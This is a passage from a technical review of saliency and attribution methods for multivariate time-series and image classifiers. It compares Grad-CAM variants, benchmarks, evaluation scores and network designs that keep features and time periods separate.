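where $S_j$ is the removed part. The answer comes from the classifier itself, so it holds even for a poor one. This was useful because their time-series classifier reached an F1 score (a combination of precision and recall) of only 0.63. The method has a gap of its own, though. If either of two parts is enough for the label, removing one at a time changes little, and both parts appear unimportant.

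### Right period, wrong features

*Benchmarking Deep Learning Interpretability in Time Series Predictions* (Ismail, Gunady and colleagues, 2020) reports the first large test of this kind on series with many features. The researchers made 70 datasets of artificial series, each with 50 features and 50 periods, by combining ten arrangements of the signal with seven kinds of background, from plain noise to several autoregressive processes (in which each value depends on earlier ones). In most datasets, the signal was a constant added to chosen entries for one class and subtracted from them for the other. These entries formed a fixed block, a block that moved from series to series, a few features over most periods, or most features over a few periods.

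They trained a temporal convolutional network, a transformer and two recurrent networks, which read a series one period at a time. They reported results only for models with accuracy above 95%. They applied ten attribution methods to each model, some based on gradients and others on changing the input. They weighted precision and recall by the map's values, so brighter mistakes counted for more.

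The methods often found the right periods but marked nearly every feature in them, so recall along the feature axis was very high and precision very low. The choice of network affected the scores more than the choice of method. For one of the recurrent networks, deleting the entries a method ranked highest reduced accuracy about as much as deleting entries at random. A steep fall in accuracy did not guarantee a good map, since the methods with the steepest falls usually had the lowest precision and recall.

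None of the ten methods was a CAM. Each one scored the input entries directly, without upsampling a smaller grid, and the maps still confused the features. Removing the upsampling step therefore may not be enough to make a map highlight the right feature.

The arrangement of the data seems to matter. When Ismail and colleagues gave the same series to an ordinary image network, which slides its filters along both axes, the gradient maps did pick out the right entries. They also got readable maps after unrolling pictures of handwritten digits into a single long feature. They conclude that the problem comes from mixing the time and feature axes, but leave the exact mechanism open. They also warn against treating every series as an image, because doing so often reduces accuracy.

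### Temporal saliency rescaling

Because the maps were better at finding periods than features, Ismail and colleagues proposed finding the periods first. Their method, temporal saliency rescaling, works with any attribution method *R*. It sets every feature in period *t* to zero, recomputes the map and adds up the changes over the whole map:

$$\Delta_t = \sum_{i,u} \left| R_{i,u}(X) - R_{i,u}(X_{\text{period } t = 0}) \right|$$

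For each period whose $\Delta_t$ exceeds a threshold, it then sets one feature at a time to zero and adds up the changes in the same way. The final importance of an entry is its period's score multiplied by its feature's score. The published pseudocode describes the second step as masking a feature in only one period, but its formula sets that feature to zero in every period.

The table below gives the area under the precision–recall curve for the temporal convolutional network.

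| Method | Fixed block | Moving block |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.331 | 0.225 |
| SmoothGrad (gradients averaged over noisy copies) | 0.294 | 0.241 |
| Deep SHAP (contributions relative to reference inputs) | 0.344 | 0.288 |
| Gradient with rescaling | 0.399 | 0.335 |

Rescaling modestly improved the plain gradient on both datasets. It did not help SmoothGrad, perhaps because the added noise makes the map change even where the mask has no effect.

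The method is also slow. A series of 50 periods and 50 features needs up to 50 + 2,500 new maps, or about 300 if only five periods pass the threshold. A faster version masks each whole period once and each whole feature once, which takes 100 maps, but it can give high scores where there is no signal. Suppose the signal is in temperature in period 3 and in vibration in period 20. Both features and both periods get high scores, so the product of the feature and period scores is also high for temperature in period 20 and vibration in period 3.

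### What later benchmarks changed

Serramazza, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Explanation Methods for Multivariate Time Series Classification*, used the same generator to test dCAM, the variant that Boniol and colleagues designed to separate the features. The signal filled 5% of the table. On three datasets, dCAM's precision was between 0.34 and 0.50 and its recall between 0.15 and 0.50, while a random map had a precision of 0.05 and a recall of 0.15. Some of the error may come from the network rather than dCAM, because the network's accuracy was only 82% or 83% on two of the datasets and it may not have learned to use the whole signal.

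A more damaging result is that the datasets can be classified without using the order of the periods. A ridge classifier, which ignores that order and gives each entry one fixed weight, classified all three perfectly, and its weights matched the mask almost perfectly. This worked because the signal was a constant in the same entries every time. Serramazza and colleagues advise against using these datasets to study time series. Their criticism applies less to the moving blocks in the original benchmark, where one fixed weight per entry would not be enough.

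Recent tests suggest that confusing the features is common but not inevitable. In *Towards A Unified Information Bottleneck Framework for Time Series Explanations*, Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2026) scored single entries in artificial series, using a transformer as the classifier. For integrated gradients, which averages the gradient along a path from a blank input, the area under the precision–recall curve was 0.576 on series with one feature but 0.330 on a four-feature version of the same task. Part of this drop may be due to the signal filling a smaller share of the table, which also lowers the score. On a different dataset with two features, the same method reached 0.869. Zheng and colleagues' own method, which trains a second network to produce the mask, reached 0.759 on the four-feature series and 0.947 on the two-feature ones.

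*TempShap* (2026) planted signals in a forecasting task instead of a classification task. The value to predict depended on one feature 8 to 10 periods earlier and another 16 to 18 periods earlier. Methods that scored whole features or whole stretches of time could not separate the two delays. Methods that scored single entries recovered both delays with each of three estimators, as did a simple control that shuffled one entry at a time. So the 2020 finding doesn't apply to every model and task, but a method still has to score entries individually to be able to find the right feature and period.

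Most planted tests miss errors that arise when features depend on one another. Ismail and colleagues, for example, generated each feature independently, whereas real sensors influence one another. If a rise in temperature causes a rise in vibration an hour later, and the classifier reads only the vibration, the temperature affects the label indirectly. *The Failures of Marginal Influence-Based Attribution Methods for Global Time Series Explanations* (2026) shows that some methods designed for time series cannot distinguish such an indirect effect from a direct one when values depend on earlier values. Detecting this error requires planting the signal in features that depend on each other.

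### Scores that trivial maps can fool

Researchers working on images have found problems with the scores as well as the maps. Average Drop, one of the most widely used scores, multiplies the image by the map, so that regions where the map is low fade towards black, and records how far the classifier's confidence falls. A small fall counts as good. But a map with the value 1 everywhere explains nothing and still gets a perfect score, because it leaves the image unchanged.

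Domeniconi and colleagues tested this weakness with 1,000 ImageNet photographs and four networks. One of their trivial maps had the value 0.5 everywhere except for one pixel at 0 and another at 1. Multiplying a photograph by this map only dims it, yet the map's Average Drop was similar to that of genuine CAMs. The map also scored misleadingly well on ADCC, an existing score that combines Average Drop with two other measures. Kim and colleagues' comparison in the previous section avoids this flaw because they kept the same share of each image for every method.

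Domeniconi and colleagues propose replacing Average Drop with ROAD, a deletion test. ROAD removes 20%, 40%, 60% and 80% of the pixels, once from the most important end and once from the least important, and averages the differences in confidence. It fills the gaps with a noisy blend of the surrounding pixels. ROAD depends only on the ranking of the pixels, so it can't tell a small bright spot from a broad glow with the same ranking. Their combined score, ARCC, adds two measures that can:

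$$\text{ARCC} = 3\left(\frac{1}{\text{coherency}} + \frac{1}{1 - \text{complexity}} + \frac{1}{\text{ROAD}}\right)^{-1}$$

Complexity is the average value of the map, so a map that highlights less gets a better score. Coherency is the correlation between the map and a second map, computed after multiplying the image by the first map. ARCC is the harmonic mean of coherency, one minus complexity, and ROAD, so it stays close to the lowest of the three. With a coherency of 0.9, a complexity of 0.2 and a ROAD of 0.3, ARCC is 0.53, while the ordinary average of the three terms is 0.67. The formula is not valid if ROAD is negative, which can happen when a map ranks the pixels in nearly the reverse of the right order.

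To find out which score best identifies good maps, Domeniconi and colleagues made images with a known answer. They placed filled or empty circles, squares and triangles on crowded scenes from the *Where's Waldo?* books. The shapes varied in colour, angle, size and position, and some were very small to make the task harder for coarse maps. Every class used the same set of backgrounds, so the networks could not use the background to identify the class. The backgrounds in the test images did not appear in the training images. The networks were about 99% accurate.

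They then computed maps with ten attribution methods, five of them CAMs, and measured how closely each map matched the true shape. ARCC correlated best with this match, and Average Drop correlated worst. On a second dataset, with the same artificial birds that Miró-Nicolau and colleagues used, ARCC and ROAD performed about equally well and Average Drop again came last. Its poor performance on both datasets is a good reason to distrust results that rest on Average Drop alone. The case for ARCC over ROAD is weaker, because it rests on one dataset where the evidence was always a compact shape. ARCC gives higher scores to maps that highlight little, so it may score a correct map too low when the evidence is spread over many entries.

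### Randomising the weights

A map should depend on what the network has learned. One check is to replace the trained weights with random ones and draw the map again. If the map hardly changes, it was mostly showing the input, such as its edges or spikes. A second check is to train the network on shuffled labels, so that it can't learn anything real about the classes, and compare its maps with those from the network trained on the correct labels.

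These checks come from a 2018 paper by Adebayo and colleagues, which found that some attribution methods produce maps that depend on neither the model nor the data. Grad-CAM passed, as Taimeskhanov, Sicre and Garreau (2024) note in *CAM-Based Methods Can See through Walls*. Passing shows only that the weights affect the map, not that the network used the parts the map highlights. The 2024 paper shows that Grad-CAM sometimes highlights parts the network did not use.

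### Highlighting what the network cannot see

Taimeskhanov and colleagues built an image classifier that could not use the bottom of the picture. They removed the last pooling layer from VGG-16, which left a 14 × 14 grid of cells. The next layer gives each cell its own weights, and they fixed the weights for the lowest nine rows at zero throughout training. The cells above those rows still draw on pixels further down, so only the bottom 54 of the photograph's 224 rows of pixels could not affect the output. The network still put the right class among its top five guesses for 87.0% of photographs, compared with 90.4% without the restriction.

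They then made 200 test images, each with two animals of the same kind, one above the other, so that the lower animal was mostly or wholly in the unseen strip. For each map, they took the square root of the sum of squared values in the strip and divided it by the same quantity for the whole map. A correct map would score 0% and a uniform one 49%. On the half of the images they assembled from ImageNet photographs, Grad-CAM scored 23% on average, six other CAM methods scored between 20% and 52%, and only HiResCAM scored 0%.

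The error arises because Grad-CAM gives each channel a single weight. Take a channel with two cells, both with the value 4, and a final layer that uses only the first cell, with a weight of 1. The gradients are 1 and 0. Grad-CAM averages them to 0.5 and multiplies both cells by that average, which gives the map (2, 2), so the unused cell looks as important as the used one. HiResCAM multiplies each cell by its own gradient and gets (4, 0). Taimeskhanov and colleagues also proved that in a simple untrained network with more than 20 filters, Grad-CAM's expected value is positive wherever the image isn't blank, including in the half that the network can't use.

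This error doesn't arise when global average pooling and one layer of weights follow the last convolution, as in the pump network. Every cell of a channel then has the same gradient, so Grad-CAM and HiResCAM give the same map. The error can arise in networks that treat positions differently after the last convolution.

HiResCAM's maps also made the opposite mistake, which its score of zero does not measure. They were blank over the lower 61% of the image, although only 24% could not affect the output. The strip in between could affect it through the receptive fields of higher cells, but stretching the map showed that influence further up the image.

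The same kind of test works for a table of sensor readings and needs no planted signal. The tester trains the network with an added step that sets one feature to zero before the first layer, then lays the map over the original table. Any brightness in that feature's row is an error, because the network never received those readings. If a one-dimensional network's map has only a time axis, it fails unless it is blank, because it gives every row the same brightness.

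## Getting a sharper map from an existing network

Someone who needs an explanation often cannot retrain the classifier, perhaps because a supplier built it. If they can run it and read its gradients, they can still compute the map differently. They can keep the position information that Grad-CAM averages away, use earlier layers with finer grids, or upsample the map with a trained model. They can also skip the map and score the input entries directly. These methods were mostly tested on photographs and medical scans, so for a table of sensor readings, the calculations each method performs are often a better guide than its published scores.

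### Keeping a separate weight for each cell

HiResCAM, which the previous section used as a comparison, skips Grad-CAM's averaging of the gradients:

$$H_c(i) = \sum_k \frac{\partial S_c}{\partial A_k(i)} \, A_k(i)$$

Draelos and Carin (2020), in *Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks*, prove that $H_c(i)$ is exactly what cell *i* adds to the class score when a single layer of weights follows the last convolution. The score is then a constant plus the sum of $w_k(i) A_k(i)$ over all channels and cells, and the gradient at each cell is the weight $w_k(i)$. The guarantee doesn't hold if more layers follow the last convolution, or for maps made from earlier layers.

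HiResCAM needs no more computation than Grad-CAM, but people may like its maps less. Draelos and Carin showed online workers 250 pairs of maps without naming the methods. For most classes, the workers judged the Grad-CAM map larger, smoother and better focused on the object. Grad-CAM also overlapped slightly better with the true outlines of objects (an IoU of 31.8% against 29.1% on one network). Draelos and Carin argue that a network may recognise a train by its tracks, so overlap with the train can't show whether an explanation is correct. In one chest scan, HiResCAM showed that their network had used the lungs to detect a lung abnormality, while Grad-CAM highlighted the heart and the body wall.

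Malware research provides some indirect support. In *Through the Static*, Brosolo, Vinod P. and Conti (2025) turned malicious files into images, masked the regions that a map ranked as unimportant, and retrained classifiers on the masked images. Masking worked better with HiResCAM than with Grad-CAM.

### Keeping only the strongest gradient pattern

Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues propose SVD-Fusion CAM, a method that lies between Grad-CAM and HiResCAM. It arranges the gradients in a matrix *G* with one row for each of the *N* cells and one column for each channel. All three methods multiply the activations, position by position, by a weight matrix *W* of the same shape and then add up the channels. HiResCAM uses *G* itself as *W*, while Grad-CAM first replaces every value in *G* with the average of its column.

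To compare the choices, suppose the activations change by a small amount Δ*A*. The class score changes by about ⟨*G*, Δ*A*⟩, the sum of the products of matching values, while the total of the map changes by ⟨*W*, Δ*A*⟩. The gap between the two has an upper limit:

$$\left|\langle G - W, \Delta A\rangle\right| \le \|G-W\|_F \, \|\Delta A\|_F$$

where $\|\cdot\|_F$ is the square root of the sum of squares. Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues therefore use $\|G-W\|_F$ as the measure of first-order error. It is zero for HiResCAM.

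Grad-CAM's matrix has rank one, so every channel has the same spatial pattern, which is always flat, multiplied by a different number. A singular value decomposition instead finds the pattern that best fits the gradients. It writes *G* as a sum of rank-one matrices $\sigma_i u_i v_i^\top$, where $u_i$ is a pattern over the cells, $v_i$ is a pattern over the channels and the strengths $\sigma_i$ are in descending order. Keeping the first *k* terms gives the rank-*k* matrix closest to *G*.

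The proof that Grad-CAM can't beat the best rank-one matrix is short. Let *p* be the flat pattern, with every value equal to $1/\sqrt{N}$. Then Grad-CAM's matrix is $pp^\top G$, and

$$\|G - pp^\top G\|_F^2 = \|G\|_F^2 - \|p^\top G\|^2 \ge \|G\|_F^2 - \sigma_1^2 = \sum_{i \ge 2} \sigma_i^2$$

The inequality holds because $\|p^\top G\|$ is at most $\sigma_1$ for every pattern $p$ of length one. The right-hand side is the squared error of the best rank-one matrix. The two errors are equal only if the flat pattern is a strongest pattern.

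A map with two cells and two channels shows the difference. Suppose every activation is 2, the first channel has a gradient of 3 in cell 1 and 0 in cell 2, and the second has a gradient of 0 in cell 1 and 1 in cell 2.

| Method | Weights in cell 1 | Weights in cell 2 | Map | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 1.5, 0.5 | 1.5, 0.5 | 4, 4 | 2.24 |
| Best rank one | 3, 0 | 0, 0 | 6, 0 | 1 |
| HiResCAM | 3, 0 | 0, 1 | 6, 2 | 0 |

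The rank-one map shows the main evidence but omits the weaker evidence in cell 2. The proof also concerns the worst case, so Grad-CAM can still do better for a particular change. For example, if every activation rises by 1, the score and Grad-CAM's total both rise by 4, but the rank-one total rises by only 3.

The proof is an argument against Grad-CAM, and it gives no reason to prefer the low-rank map to HiResCAM, which has no first-order error. Truncation is used because it concentrates the map, but it also discards much of the gradient. In Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues' networks, the strongest pattern held only 30% to 35% of the squared gradient at the last layer, and the five strongest together held 63% to 69%.

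Software returns $u_1$ and $v_1$ with an arbitrary sign. This doesn't affect their product, but a custom implementation that uses $v_1$ alone as channel weights can reverse the map, as happened on every brain scan described below.

None of this helps at a layer that feeds global average pooling directly. The flat pattern is correct there, so Grad-CAM, HiResCAM and the low-rank method all give the same map. Many standard image classifiers, including ResNets and DenseNets, end this way. The blur in their last-layer maps comes from the grid and the receptive fields, and better weights can't reduce it.

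### Using earlier layers

In the 48 × 10 example, the first layer has 120 cells and the last has 12. By the four-cell rule, using the first layer instead of the last reduces the smallest event that a map can show reliably from 160 entries to 16 (4 periods by 4 features). A single entry still fills only a quarter of a first-layer cell, so no layer of this network has a grid fine enough to show one reliably.

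Maps from early layers show position more precisely but contain less information about the class. A cell in the first layer responds to a simple pattern, such as a sudden rise, which may occur in every class. Later layers determine whether the rise counts as evidence for a fault, and the gradient must carry that information back. Over many layers, the gradient becomes erratic from one position to the next, a problem known as shattered gradients. *Relevance-CAM* (2021) attributes the noise in gradient-based maps from intermediate layers to this problem. *Rethinking Class Activation Maps for Segmentation* (2023) also describes shallow maps as having finer information about the object but more noise.

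**LayerCAM.** Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, in *LayerCAM*, make maps from several layers and combine them. They keep a separate weight for each cell, as HiResCAM does, but set negative gradients to zero:

$$L_c(i) = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial A_k(i)}\Big) A_k(i)\Big)$$

LayerCAM needs one forward and one backward pass, but it ignores channels that count against the class. In the pump network, the second feature map has a negative weight, so LayerCAM leaves it out and gives a map in the proportions 2, 8, 4 instead of 2, 10, 6.

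Because LayerCAM uses only positive weights, its maps may mostly show where the activations are large. Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues replaced the final layer of a trained classifier with random weights and recomputed the maps. The new LayerCAM maps had a rank correlation of 0.92 with the originals, compared with 0.33 for Grad-CAM and 0.27 for HiResCAM. Although they tested LayerCAM on the last layer, not on the earlier layers it was designed for, maps that barely change after the classifier stops working are poor evidence about the classifier.

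*Winsor-CAM* (Wall, Wang and colleagues, 2025) computes a Grad-CAM map for every convolutional layer, stretches the maps to a common size and adds them with one weight per layer. Each layer's weight comes from the average or maximum of its channel weights. To stop a few layers from dominating, the method reduces any layer weight above a chosen percentile to the value at that percentile. Lowering the percentile shifts the emphasis from whole objects to fine detail from early layers. The method still needs only one forward and one backward pass.

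On photographs, with the classifier DenseNet121, the IoU with the object was 46.8%, against 39.0% for Grad-CAM. But the 46.8% is an upper limit, because Wall and colleagues used the correct answer to choose the best percentile for each image. They meant this to represent an expert adjusting the setting, but an expert who doesn't know the answer can't choose that way, and could adjust the percentile until the map matches what they expect. With the same percentile for every image, even the worst setting beat FullGrad, another method that combines all layers. That supports the layer weighting but doesn't show an advantage over Grad-CAM.

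**Poly-CAM.** Englebert, Cornu and De Vleeschouwer (2022), in *Poly-CAM*, avoid gradients. They start with the last layer's map and work backwards. At each step they stretch the current map $P_{l+1}$ to the grid of the layer before it and multiply it by that layer's own map:

$$P_l = \mathrm{LNorm}\Big(\mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k w_{l,k} A_{l,k}\Big)\Big) \odot \mathrm{up}(P_{l+1})$$

Here ⊙ means multiplication position by position, and LNorm divides each value by the average of its block, which is the area covered by one cell of the coarser map. The coarse map therefore sets how much importance each block gets, while the earlier layer determines how that importance is distributed within the block. Suppose the pump network had an earlier layer with one cell per period, and the values for periods 3 and 4 were 6 and 2. Their average is 4, so LNorm gives 1.5 and 0.5. The coarse cell's value of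 10 then becomes 15 and 5, which still average 10.

Englebert and colleagues weight each channel by using it as a mask on the input. They record how much the class probability rises when only the part the channel highlights is visible, how much it falls when that part is hidden, or both. The five VGG-16 layers they use have 1,472 channels in total, so measuring both takes 2,944 runs of the network per image.

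**RefineCAM**, by Domeniconi and colleagues, computes a CAM at a chosen early layer and at selected deeper ones, upsamples them all to the input size and multiplies them position by position. A position with values of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1 gets 0.081, so it stays bright only if its value is high in every map. Multiplying can remove noise, but it can't restore anything missing from one of the maps.

They applied this to five CAM methods on four networks, using 1,000 photographs. Their combined score, ARCC, rose in 13 of the 20 cases and fell in the other seven. For Grad-CAM++, it rose from 0.37 to 0.51 on ResNet18 but fell from 0.15 to 0.07 on Swin-Tiny, a transformer. For Guided Grad-CAM, which already includes pixel-level gradients, it fell on all four networks.

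The gains are less impressive because they are relative to the same method at the shallowest layer, where CAMs are known to be noisy, rather than to the usual last-layer map. Multiplying maps also tends to shrink the highlighted area, which can raise ARCC whether or not the right part remains highlighted.

Poly-CAM and RefineCAM both depend on the coarse map highlighting the right place, an assumption that *Trustworthy Machine Learning* calls "a huge leap of trust". In the 48 × 10 example, a spike in period 11 can appear in periods 17 to 24 of the stretched map. If nothing else in that map is bright, multiplying by it suppresses the earlier layers' correct signal at period 11 and keeps whatever those layers show in periods 17 to 24.

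### How much earlier layers helped on scans and photographs

Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues compute a low-rank map from the deepest layer at each grid size, then take a weighted average of the maps instead of multiplying layers together. They chose the layers, weights and rank using separate training images. For brain scans they combined 30 × 30 and 8 × 8 grids, and for photographs 28 × 28 and 7 × 7.

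The method was tested on 859 MRI slices from BRISC 2025, with tumours outlined, and 1,401 photographs from PASCAL VOC 2012, with boxes around the objects. Lift is the share of the map's total value that falls inside the target, divided by the target's share of the image, so a uniform map scores 1. The table gives median lift and the pointing game score, which is the percentage of images where the map's peak was inside the target.

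| Method | MRI: lift | MRI: peak inside | Photographs: lift | Photographs: peak inside |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 1.65 | 19.9% | 1.53 | 89.0% |
| LayerCAM | 1.67 | 30.7% | 1.37 | 84.8% |
| HiResCAM | 2.02 | 25.4% | 1.63 | 91.4% |
| SVD-Fusion CAM, last layer only | 2.19 | 25.8% | 1.72 | 91.2% |
| SVD-Fusion CAM, two layers | 2.31 | 43.3% | 1.71 | 94.7% |

The methods differ even at the last layer because these networks have a nonlinear step between the explained layer and the pooling. Low-rank weights alone barely moved the peak compared with HiResCAM. Adding the finer layer produced nearly all of the improvement from 25.4% to 43.3%, and the peak still missed the tumour in more than half of the scans.

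However, adding a layer to a similar method with only one weight per channel reduced the share of peaks inside the tumour from 20.5% to 18.7%. Earlier layers seem to be useful only with a separate weight for each cell.

The gain from adding the finer layer depended strongly on the size of the target, as the four-cell rule predicts. The share of peaks that fell inside the object rose by 21 percentage points in photographs where the object filled less than 5% of the image, and by 1 point where it filled more than 35%. Pituitary tumours filled an average of 0.9 cells of the 8 × 8 grid, and the finer layer raised the share of peaks inside them from 7.3% to 27.7%.

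For large objects, the finer layer made the map worse in other ways, reducing both IoU and the share of the map's value inside the box. Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues found that these effects changed from harmful to helpful at an object size between 3.3 and 4.5 cells, which agrees only roughly with their estimate of four. They averaged over all objects below a given size, so these figures are average sizes in mixed groups, and the crossover for an individual object may differ.

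A tumour that fills enough cells can still get a poor map. Gliomas and meningiomas, two other types of tumour, filled a similar number of cells (2.5 and 3.0), but the median lift was 1.73 for gliomas and 4.20 for meningiomas. Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues suggest that the classifier may recognise gliomas partly from the swelling around them, which is outside the outline. If so, a correct map for a glioma would get a low score.

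Better localisation also didn't mean better faithfulness. On the MRI scans, the two-layer map did worse than HiResCAM in the deletion test (0.51 against 0.44; lower is better) and about the same in the insertion test. On the photographs, the two methods were close in both tests. SVD-Fusion CAM is therefore best suited to finding where to look first when the target is small. It took only 3% longer to run than Grad-CAM.

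### Learned upsamplers

Linear interpolation blurs across visible boundaries because it does not use the input image. A learned upsampler uses the image as a guide. *JAFAR* (Couairon, Chambon and colleagues, 2025) describes the colour and texture at each output position, then compares this with a description of each coarse grid cell that also includes the network's own features. The comparison determines how much weight each cell gets at that position, and the new feature values are the weighted averages of the old ones.

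Couairon and colleagues train the JAFAR upsampler by running a network on a photograph and on a copy two to four times smaller. JAFAR learns to predict the features of the larger photograph from those of the smaller one. Training takes 100,000 steps on one graphics processor and leaves the original network unchanged. But every network needs its own upsampler, and a few hundred sensor tables may not be enough data to train one.

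For Grad-CAM maps, JAFAR scored 73.3 on ADCC, the older combined score that includes Average Drop, against 61.7 for bilinear interpolation. Nearly all of this advantage comes from highlighting smaller areas of the image, which may or may not be the right ones. JAFAR's complexity, the part of ADCC that measures how much of the image is highlighted, was 44.1%, against 59.9% for bilinear interpolation. If JAFAR had matched the complexity of the bilinear maps and kept its own values for the other two parts, it would have scored about 62.5.

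A sharp edge in the input image is also not necessarily an edge in the classifier's evidence. An ordinary upsampled map is a fixed matrix times the cell values. When each channel has a single weight, JAFAR's map is also a matrix times the cell values, but the matrix depends on the image. The classifier still contributes one number per cell, and the detail within a cell comes from the image. If a cell covers half of a dog and some grass, and the network used only the dog's collar, JAFAR can draw a sharp line between the dog and the grass without showing that the collar mattered.

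The training target doesn't solve this problem, because JAFAR learns to predict what the network would compute for a larger image, which the network didn't compute when it made the decision. These predictions do help with other tasks. JAFAR raised pixel-labelling accuracy on VOC photographs from 80.7% to 84.4% (mean IoU), because the edge of an object is usually also an edge in the picture.

The blanked-feature test from the previous section can check whether the upsampler has copied edges from the input. The tester sets one feature to zero before it enters the network but gives the upsampler the original table. Any edge in the map that matches the blanked feature must then come from the upsampler. A table of sensor readings is a hard case because a temperature spike has sharp edges whether or not the network used it.

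### Scoring the entries directly

Input-level attribution gives each entry its own score, so there is nothing to stretch. The simplest version multiplies each entry by the gradient of the class score with respect to that entry, which is HiResCAM applied to the input. Integrated gradients averages the gradient along a straight path from a baseline *x′*, such as a table of zeros, to the actual input *x*:

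$$\mathrm{IG}_j = (x_j - x'_j)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial S_c}{\partial x_j}\big(x' + t(x-x')\big)\,dt$$

The scores add up to the difference between the class score for the input and for the baseline. For the pump table, with a baseline of zero, they are:

| Period | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature | 0.33 | 0.67 | 1.33 | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0 |
| Vibration | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2.67 | 0 | 0 |

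They add up to 6, the "fault" score, and separate the two spikes that the CAM blended. Vibration in period 4 contributes twice as much as temperature in period 3.

The pump network is an unusually easy case because its score is a weighted sum of the entries in this range. Gradients in a deep network are erratic, and Englebert and colleagues describe the resulting maps as many scattered, peaky spots. Draelos and Carin note that multiplying the gradient by the input can fail the random-weights test, because the input's pattern shows through even when the network has learned nothing. This is much the same problem as JAFAR's borrowed edges.

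Domeniconi and colleagues included these methods in their ARCC comparison. Integrated gradients scored between 0.17 and 0.44 on the four networks, while the best refined CAM scored between 0.49 and 0.65. On VGG11, DeepLift, an input-level method that compares activations with those for a reference input, had the highest score (0.54). ARCC may undervalue maps of scattered evidence, as the previous section explained. Ismail and colleagues found with their artificial series that scoring the input directly doesn't ensure that the right feature stands out.

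Occlusion replaces part of the input with a blank value and records how far the score falls. It needs no gradients, so it works even for a classifier that only returns scores. For photographs, Englebert and colleagues used patches of 64 × 64 pixels, moved 8 pixels at a time, which takes 441 runs for an image of 224 × 224. Patches this large make the map blurry again, since each covers four cells of a 7 × 7 map. A table is small enough to blank each entry separately, which takes 480 runs for the 48 × 10 example. Integrated gradients usually needs 20 to 50 forward and backward passes, whatever the number of entries.

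Occlusion, like the part-removal test in the previous section, misses evidence that appears twice. SHAP avoids this by averaging the effect of adding an entry over all the orders in which the entries could be added. If either of two spikes alone raises the score by 1 and adding the other has no further effect, each gets 0.5. With 480 entries there are 2⁴⁸⁰ combinations, so software has to estimate the SHAP values, usually from a sample, which adds noise.

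For a much longer series, a coarse map can reduce the work. Each cell in the example network's map depends on at most 135 entries, so a person can investigate why a cell is bright by blanking only those entries and watching the cell's value.

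## Designing a network that keeps features and periods separate

Someone who can train a new classifier can avoid many of these problems. A stride of 1 and enough padding make the map as long as the series, while short filters and few layers ensure that each cell blends only a few periods. Keeping the features separate is harder, because the classifier may need to compare them. Designs differ mainly in where the filters first combine the features.

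### Filters that cover one feature at a time

The simplest design never combines them. Its filters are one feature wide and slide along each row of the table separately. Boniol and colleagues call such a network a cCNN and use it as a baseline for dCAM, their own method. Suppose the pump network had one filter of this kind, three periods long, with weights of one third, a stride of 1 and one zero at each end. With a final weight of 1, the map would be:

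| Period | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature | 2 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 2 | 1 |
| Vibration | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 |

The map has one cell per entry, so it needs no upsampling. Brightness in the vibration row can't come from the temperature readings, but the filter still spreads each spike over three periods.

If the network ends with global average pooling and one layer of weights, the class score is a sum of separate contributions from each feature. This makes the map easy to read, but it limits what the network can learn. Suppose the pump is faulty only when temperature and vibration rise in the same period. Moving the vibration spike from period 4 to period 3, where the temperature spikes, doesn't change the average of the vibration row, so the score is the same whether or not the spikes coincide.

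The score also stays the same if the two rows swap places, because both rows share the same filter and final weight. The network therefore can't distinguish a temperature spike from an equal vibration spike. A designer can fix this by averaging each row separately and giving each row its own final weights. This still keeps the features apart, but it doesn't help the network detect coincidences between the rows.

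The restriction lowers accuracy somewhat on real data. Boniol and colleagues compared the designs on 23 public datasets and found an average accuracy of 0.70 for the cCNN and 0.76 for an ordinary network with the same layers. The gap was smaller for residual networks (0.75 against 0.77).

### MTEX-CNN: features first, then combinations

*MTEX-CNN* (2019) presents a network that processes the features separately in a first stage and combines them in a second. Assaf and Schumann describe its layers in *Explainable Deep Neural Networks for Multivariate Time Series Predictions* (2019). For the 48 × 10 example, the first-stage filters slide along each of the ten features separately and produce feature maps with ten rows. A 1 × 1 filter then takes a weighted sum of these maps at each position to produce a single map with ten rows. The second-stage filters span all ten rows and slide along time,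 so their feature maps have only a time axis.

Assaf and Schumann apply Grad-CAM to the last layer of each stage. The first stage gives a map over both features and periods, and the second gives a map over periods only, for all the features together.

The first map has one row per feature, but it may have fewer columns than there are periods. In the version that Fauvel and colleagues compared with their own network, XCM, the filters move more than one period at a time, so software has to stretch the maps along the time axis. For example, two layers with a stride of 2 would reduce 48 periods to 12, and each cell would then cover four periods of one feature. That is much finer than the 40 entries per cell in the original example, but still too coarse to single out an entry.

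Assaf and Schumann tested the network by having it predict which of six bands a solar power plant's average output over four days would fall into, based on nine features such as temperature and sunlight. It was right 86% of the time on test data, compared with 87% for an ordinary one-dimensional network. The map highlighted periods with little sunlight at the plant when the network predicted the lowest band, and periods when sunlight and plant temperature were high when it predicted the highest. Both maps are sensible, but they are only two examples, and nobody knows which entries the network used.

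*MTEX-CNN* also reports that retraining the network on only the features the maps ranked highest gave similar performance to training on all features. The highest-ranked features therefore contain enough information for the task, but the original network may not have relied on them, because sensors often duplicate one another and a different selection might have worked as well.

### XCM: two branches side by side

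In XCM, Fauvel and colleagues put the two kinds of filter in parallel instead of one after the other. In the first branch, filters one feature wide slide along each row, and a 1 × 1 filter reduces the result to one map with the same shape as the input. In the second branch, filters that span all the features slide over the original input and produce a single row. The network appends this row to the first branch's map, so the 48 × 10 example becomes 48 × 11, and another layer of filters combines all 11 rows.

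Every layer has a stride of 1 and enough padding to preserve the length of the series. A Grad-CAM map from the first branch therefore has one cell per entry, and a map from the second has one cell per period.

A cell can still blend many periods, because XCM's filters span a chosen fraction of the series. If that fraction is a fifth, each filter covers about ten of the 48 periods, and a single spike can brighten about ten cells in its row.

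Fauvel and colleagues made 20 artificial series of 100 periods, in which a planted window at periods 60 to 80 distinguished the classes. The intersection over union (IoU) of the map and the window was 0.65 for XCM and about 0.4 for MTEX-CNN. A map that marked all of a 20-entry window would have an IoU of 0.65 if it also marked 11 entries outside the window, and 0.4 if it also marked 30.

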